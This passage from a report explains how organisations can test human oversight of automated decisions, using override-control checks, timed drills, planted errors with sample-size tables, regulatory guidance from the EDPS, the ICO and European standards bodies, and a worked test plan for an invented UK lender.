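The formula also holds only if the test finds every fault. If a yearly test finds 80 per cent of them and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years, the average chance of failure is 0.8 × 0.00876 + 0.2 × 0.0876, or about 0.025. That is nearly three times the figure for a complete test. Testers therefore have to use the control under the conditions in which people will need it. The trim wheel of the 737 MAX, for example, was easy to turn on the ground but could be very hard to turn at high speed in flight.

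λT/2 applies to faults that appear at random, such as a corroded contact. It says nothing about a design that never worked, which a thorough test before first use should reveal. Software does not wear out, but an update can disable an override overnight, so testers should also repeat the test after every change.

### Timed drills with ordinary staff

Airlines are the best model for testing speed and skill. Their pilots regularly return to a simulator, where an instructor can introduce faults too dangerous to create in flight. Comparing the A330 crews who had a procedure for a fault with those who met the same fault without one suggests how much preparation can matter.

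A bank or hospital can run a similar drill in a copy of its software. Participants should be the people who would be on duty in a real failure, with their usual workload and interruptions. Someone who helped build the system, or who knows which fault is coming, will probably respond faster. Some drills should take place at night or at the end of the month, when staff are fewest or busiest. If the person who can authorise a shutdown is often unreachable at those times, the drill should include the wait.

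Observers should time the drill from the start of the fault, because timing it from the alarm leaves out the time people need to notice. They should also record when staff recognise the fault and get permission, and when the system stops, so that the organisation knows which delay to reduce.

The average time staff take to stop a system can be misleading. Suppose wrong decisions go out by letter after 60 minutes. If staff stop the system in 20 minutes in nine drills but need 200 in the tenth, the average is 38 minutes, which is within the limit even though one drill in ten ended too late. The pass mark should therefore be based on the share of drills that staff finish in time.

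Staff get better at a drill by repeating it, which is useful training but makes later results less informative. The first attempt after several months without practice is the fairest test, because a real fault will probably come after such a gap. Varying the fault also helps, since staff may otherwise learn one sequence of clicks. The EDPS recommends showing staff examples of system failures during training and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias.

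### Planted errors and Threat Image Projection

A planted error is a known wrong output that testers put into a reviewer's work to see whether the reviewer catches it. Because the testers know how many errors they planted, they can calculate the share the reviewer caught. An organisation usually cannot calculate this share for ordinary errors, because it learns about only some of the ones its reviewers missed.

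Airport security tests baggage screeners on the job with a method called Threat Image Projection. While a screener examines X-ray images of luggage, the software adds the image of a fictional threat, such as a weapon, at unpredictable intervals. The screener has to respond as if it were real. The software immediately tells the screener whether they identified the threat, and the airport can use the results to choose further training.

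The EDPS recommends the method to keep people attentive when real failures are rare. It gives no figures for how many threats screeners detect or how much the projected images improve their detection of real ones. If a screener catches 45 of 50 projected threats, the measured detection rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 78 to 97. To show that the projections made screeners better, an airport would also need to compare them with screeners who had not worked with projected images.

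Even a precise score applies only to the kinds of threat in the image library. Screeners may also learn to recognise the test images, for example because a projected knife has sharper edges than the objects around it. Loan officers could similarly notice that fictional applicants have no previous correspondence. Testers can reduce this problem by modelling test cases on past errors, changing the cases often and running them at irregular times.

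Testers can also compare how often reviewers catch planted errors and real ones. If reviewers catch 95 per cent of the planted errors but only 40 per cent of the real errors that a second review finds, the planted errors are probably too easy or too recognisable. Planting more errors gives faster results but may inflate the measured detection rate, because frequent errors make reviewers more alert.

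The planted errors should include the cases that reviewers are most likely to skim. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated automated recruitment tools and frequently found that hiring managers were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who was trained to review every score but looked mainly at the candidates the software marked green, and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. A test with errors only among the green candidates would have missed this, so an employer should plant some good candidates among the red ones.

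Fairness is harder to test because people may disagree about which output is wrong, as Langer and colleagues point out. Testers can still plant pairs of applications that differ only in a characteristic such as nationality, submitting the two at different times, and see whether reviewers treat them alike. This works even if people disagree about who deserved the job, as long as they agree that nationality should not decide it.

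A planted error must never reach a patient or applicant. In airport screening, the planted weapon exists only in the image, so missing it does not put a weapon on an aircraft. A lender can use fictional applicants, but its software must block the letter, the payment and any report to a credit agency whatever the reviewer decides. A hospital should use altered copies of old records in a separate system, because if testers put a wrong drug order into a current patient's chart, a nurse could act on it before the testers stepped in. The organisation also has to keep planted cases out of its statistics and the data it uses to retrain the model.

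Staff should know that testers plant errors, but not when. If managers punish reviewers for missing a planted error, reviewers will have a reason to reject anything doubtful. They would then catch more planted errors but also override more correct decisions, so testers need to count both.

### How many errors to plant

An organisation needs a test of 59 planted errors, with none missed, to claim with 95 per cent confidence that its reviewers catch at least 95 per cent of errors. If their true detection rate were exactly 95 per cent, the chance of catching all of n independent planted errors would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1 per cent for 58 errors and 4.9 per cent for 59. A team at or below 95 per cent would therefore catch all 59 less than one time in 20.

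Testers can allow misses if they plant more errors. The table gives the number of planted errors needed at the same level of confidence.

| Detection rate to be shown | No misses allowed | One miss allowed | Two misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Testers have to choose in advance how many errors to plant and how many misses to allow. If they plant 59, see one miss and then decide to continue to 93, a weak team gets a second chance to pass and the confidence is lower than 95 per cent.

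Good reviewers can also easily fail the smallest test. A team that catches 99 per cent of errors would have only a 55 per cent chance of catching all 59. With 124 errors and two misses allowed, the same team would pass 87 per cent of the time. The larger test takes more work but is less likely to send a competent team for retraining.

A team's result does not apply to each of its members. If ten reviewers get about six planted errors each and nobody misses any, the team passes, but a reviewer who catches six out of six could still have a true detection rate as low as 61 per cent. The calculation is also valid only if the errors are independent and representative, so fifty-nine copies of the same misread payslip would show only that the team can spot that payslip.

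### Whether reviewers act on what they notice

A reviewer may notice an error and let it stand. To measure this, testers need to know what reviewers think as well as what they do. In some weeks, the software could ask reviewers for a one-click opinion on each recommendation before they decide as usual. Only a test team outside the reviewers' management would see these opinions, and it would report totals without names. Reviewers would work without the question in other weeks, and testers would randomly divide a set of planted errors between the two kinds of week.

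Suppose reviewers privately mark 56 of 60 planted errors as wrong but override only 41 of 60 in the ordinary weeks. The gap is 25 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 12 to 38. Training reviewers to spot errors would achieve little, because they already spot most of them.

Part of the gap may instead arise because a question about every recommendation probably makes reviewers look harder. But if reviewers overrode only 44 of the 56 errors they had marked in the weeks with the question, they knowingly let 12 stand, which inattention cannot explain. The real number may be higher, because some reviewers will feel awkward about accepting an output they have just called wrong, and others will not believe that their answers are confidential.

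For decisions that are not urgent, the EDPS suggests asking people for their own decision before they see the system's. If a reviewer first gives the right answer and then changes it to match a wrong recommendation, the recommendation has made the decision worse. Testers would have to ask the reviewer whether they trusted the machine too much or feared the consequences of disagreeing, because the changed answer is consistent with both.

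The organisation should also have a second reviewer check a random sample of accepted cases, because an audit of overrides alone can find false overrides but not missed errors. The second reviewer should not know what the first one decided. The EDPS describes this as a parallel form of the four-eyes principle, in which two people assess a case independently, and notes that it avoids bias from the first judgement. If the second reviewer finds 6 errors in 300 accepted cases, the estimated error rate among accepted cases is 2 per cent, and the true rate is probably between 0.7 and 4.3 per cent.

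Such a sample can easily miss a problem that affects a small group. If 30 of the 300 cases concern people with disabilities and none of those 30 contains an error, the error rate for that group could still be almost 10 per cent. The EDPS recommends samples that can reveal differences between groups, and more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also warns that sampling usually happens after a decision has taken effect, and that errors outside the sample may go uncorrected. Sampling can therefore show how well reviewers work, but it cannot replace reviewing each case.

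Finally, the organization needs to find out what happened to people who overrode the system. Their appraisals, bonuses and disciplinary records may show whether managers counted overrides against them, and former employees may speak more openly than current ones. The most informative cases are reasonable overrides that turned out to be wrong. If managers reprimanded those reviewers, their colleagues have probably heard about it, even if the written policy forbids such reprimands.

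### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not expressly require anyone to demonstrate an override with the staff who will use it, but a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends regular external audits. These would examine how far staff depend on the system, whether they have enough time and information to intervene, and whether the organisation encourages them to challenge outputs. The briefing also suggests simulating anomalies to check whether staff are paying attention. It does not interpret the law, so ignoring its advice would not in itself be illegal.

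In the UK, the legal question is whether a decision has "meaningful human involvement". If it does not, the law treats the decision as solely automated, and the organisation must provide safeguards when the effects are significant. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft chapter of its guidance on automated decisions, gives five criteria. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
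- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The person should apply these criteria to every decision before it takes effect. The ICO does not accept occasional spot checks, because unchecked decisions would have no meaningful human involvement. It also wants a record of how the person was involved. But the criteria do not include a test in which the person must catch and change a wrong output.

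The ICO came closer to this in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), it wanted regular monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and could not show they had genuinely assessed its outputs. It also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system. An organisation could meet the first demand with evidence of careful review, even if no reviewer had ever overridden the system.

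Self-reports cannot reliably replace such evidence. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84 per cent of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked automated outputs, and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. But in the ICO's recruitment study, most employers believed they had meaningful human involvement, while the evidence indicated that they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The two studies covered different organisations, so the survey answers may be accurate for many firms. Still, the recruitment study shows that an employer can easily be mistaken about its own reviewers.

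The March 2026 version of the ICO's guidance was a consultation draft, and the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says it will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) expects that courts will have to take the finished code into account in relevant cases, which would give it more weight than ordinary guidance. A requirement to test reviewers would therefore matter more in the code than in the draft.

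European standards may become more specific. Standards are voluntary, but once the European Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. On 7 August, the German standards body DIN published *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), its edition of a European draft on human oversight, with a public enquiry until 7 October. Its contents list includes clauses on the timeframe for a reaction, overload and testing for automation bias, as well as separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing a system to a safe state.

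These headings match several steps of an override, and a clause on testing for automation bias could require tests that give real people wrong outputs. But the clause might also allow a provider to test once, in a laboratory with volunteers, which would reveal little about a particular bank's staff and targets. The headings alone don't show which kind of test the draft would require.

Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the European standards bodies can skip the formal vote on certain AI standards after a positive enquiry and leave comments for the next version. If they do this with the human oversight draft, its wording could become final quickly, and objections to a weak testing clause may not change the first edition.

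A guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's national AI supervisor, includes a section titled "Awareness. Forced error" among its measures for human oversight. The guide is not legally binding, and none of Article 14, the EDPS briefing and the ICO's draft criteria requires a demonstrated override. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete, testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify it afterwards as the best possible. They suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, using the tests where a checklist does not give a clear enough answer.

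### A test plan for a lender

In an invented example, a UK lender has eight reviewers who decide 24,000 loan applications in six months, spending ten minutes on each. A model recommends approving or refusing each application, and the software sends the decision letter 60 minutes after the reviewer decides. In its risk assessment, the lender assumes that the model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and that reviewers override at least 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and fewer than 2 per cent of right ones.

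The lender first has to define a wrong recommendation. Nobody can know whether a borderline applicant would have repaid, so the planted errors should concern facts that reviewers can check. For example, the model may have read a monthly income as a yearly one or included a debt that belongs to another person with the same name. A recommendation is wrong if correcting the error would change the result under the lender's policy.

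| What the test covers | Test and sample | Pass mark | What a failure triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control | Reject, reverse and stop decisions on fictional applications, every month and after each software change | Every function works, and the result is unchanged the next morning | The lender holds all letters until the repair and checks every override since the last successful test |
| Time | 46 unannounced drills a year in which the duty manager has to stop a faulty batch of letters | At most one takes longer than 60 minutes | The lender delays letters for longer and removes the slowest step |
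| Noticing and judging | 60 planted errors in weeks with the confidential question | Reviewers fail to mark at most six | The lender changes the screen, the training or the time per case, and adds a second reviewer for the types of error missed |
| The whole review, including willingness | 60 planted errors in ordinary weeks | Reviewers accept at most six | The lender stops counting the review as a safeguard until it passes a new test |
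| False overrides | Blind second reviews of random cases, until 600 recommendations have proved right | The first reviewers overrode at most six of the 600 | The lender examines the reasons for these overrides and clarifies when staff should override |

Each pass mark supports a claim with 95 per cent confidence. One late drill in 46 shows that managers stop the letters in time at least 90 per cent of the time. Six misses in 60 show a detection rate of at least 80 per cent, and six false overrides in 600 show a rate below 2 per cent. A team with a true detection rate of 95 per cent would pass each test of 60 about 97 times in 100.

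Even if the review only just meets these claims, it still improves the decisions. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers correct 40 of them and wrongly override 19 of the 950 right ones, which leaves 29 errors instead of 50. Gaube and colleagues describe a more demanding goal, synergy, in which people and AI together perform better than either does alone. To claim synergy, the lender would also have to measure how well its reviewers decide without the model.

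The monthly interval for testing the control comes from the approximation λT/2, where λ is the rate of undetected faults and T is the time between tests. If an undetected software fault disables an override about once in two years, monthly tests keep the average chance that it will fail when needed near 2 per cent. With yearly tests, the chance would be about 21 per cent, calculated exactly. Automated checks could run every night at little extra cost, but a person should still do the monthly test with an ordinary employee's login, because a test account may have permissions that reviewers lack.

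Comparing the results from the two sets of 60 planted errors helps the lender choose a remedy. If reviewers pass the test with the confidential question but fail the one in the ordinary weeks, managers should look at targets, written reasons and supervisors' approvals before they order more training. They should also read all eight reviewers' appraisals for signs that reviewers were marked down for overrides. If reviewers fail both tests, they probably lack the time, information or knowledge to find the errors.

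The lender can also use the blind second reviews to check the planted-error result. To find 600 right recommendations, it will need to review about 632 cases, of which about 32 will contain real errors. If the first reviewers caught only half of these real errors but nearly all the planted ones, the lender should not trust the planted-error result. The sample is small, but a gap of that size would be hard to explain by chance.

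If reviewers missed most of the misread incomes, the lender should also search its earlier refusals for the same mistake and reopen the affected cases. Until the review passes a new test, the lender would be prudent to treat its decisions as solely automated under UK law. That means telling applicants about the decision, letting them put their case and contest the result, and giving them access to a person who can change it.

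The lender should record every attempt and must not repeat a failed test until it has changed something, because a team can eventually pass by chance. A team that catches exactly 80 per cent of errors has about a 3 per cent chance of passing a test of 60. If nothing changes and it takes five tests, its chance of passing at least one is about 14 per cent.

Over six months, the second reviews would take about 158 hours at 15 minutes each. Preparing 120 planted errors would take another 60 hours at half an hour each, and reviewing them would take 20. Excluding the drills, the total is about 6 per cent of the 4,000 hours that reviewers spend on applications. A lender with 2,000 applications a year could not copy the plan, because 120 planted errors would be so frequent that staff would expect them. It could plant 14 and allow no misses. Passing that test would still support a claim of 80 per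 cent detection, but a team that catches 95 per cent of errors would fail it about half the time. Planting 30 errors over two years and allowing two misses would be fairer to the reviewers, though a weak review could go undetected for longer.
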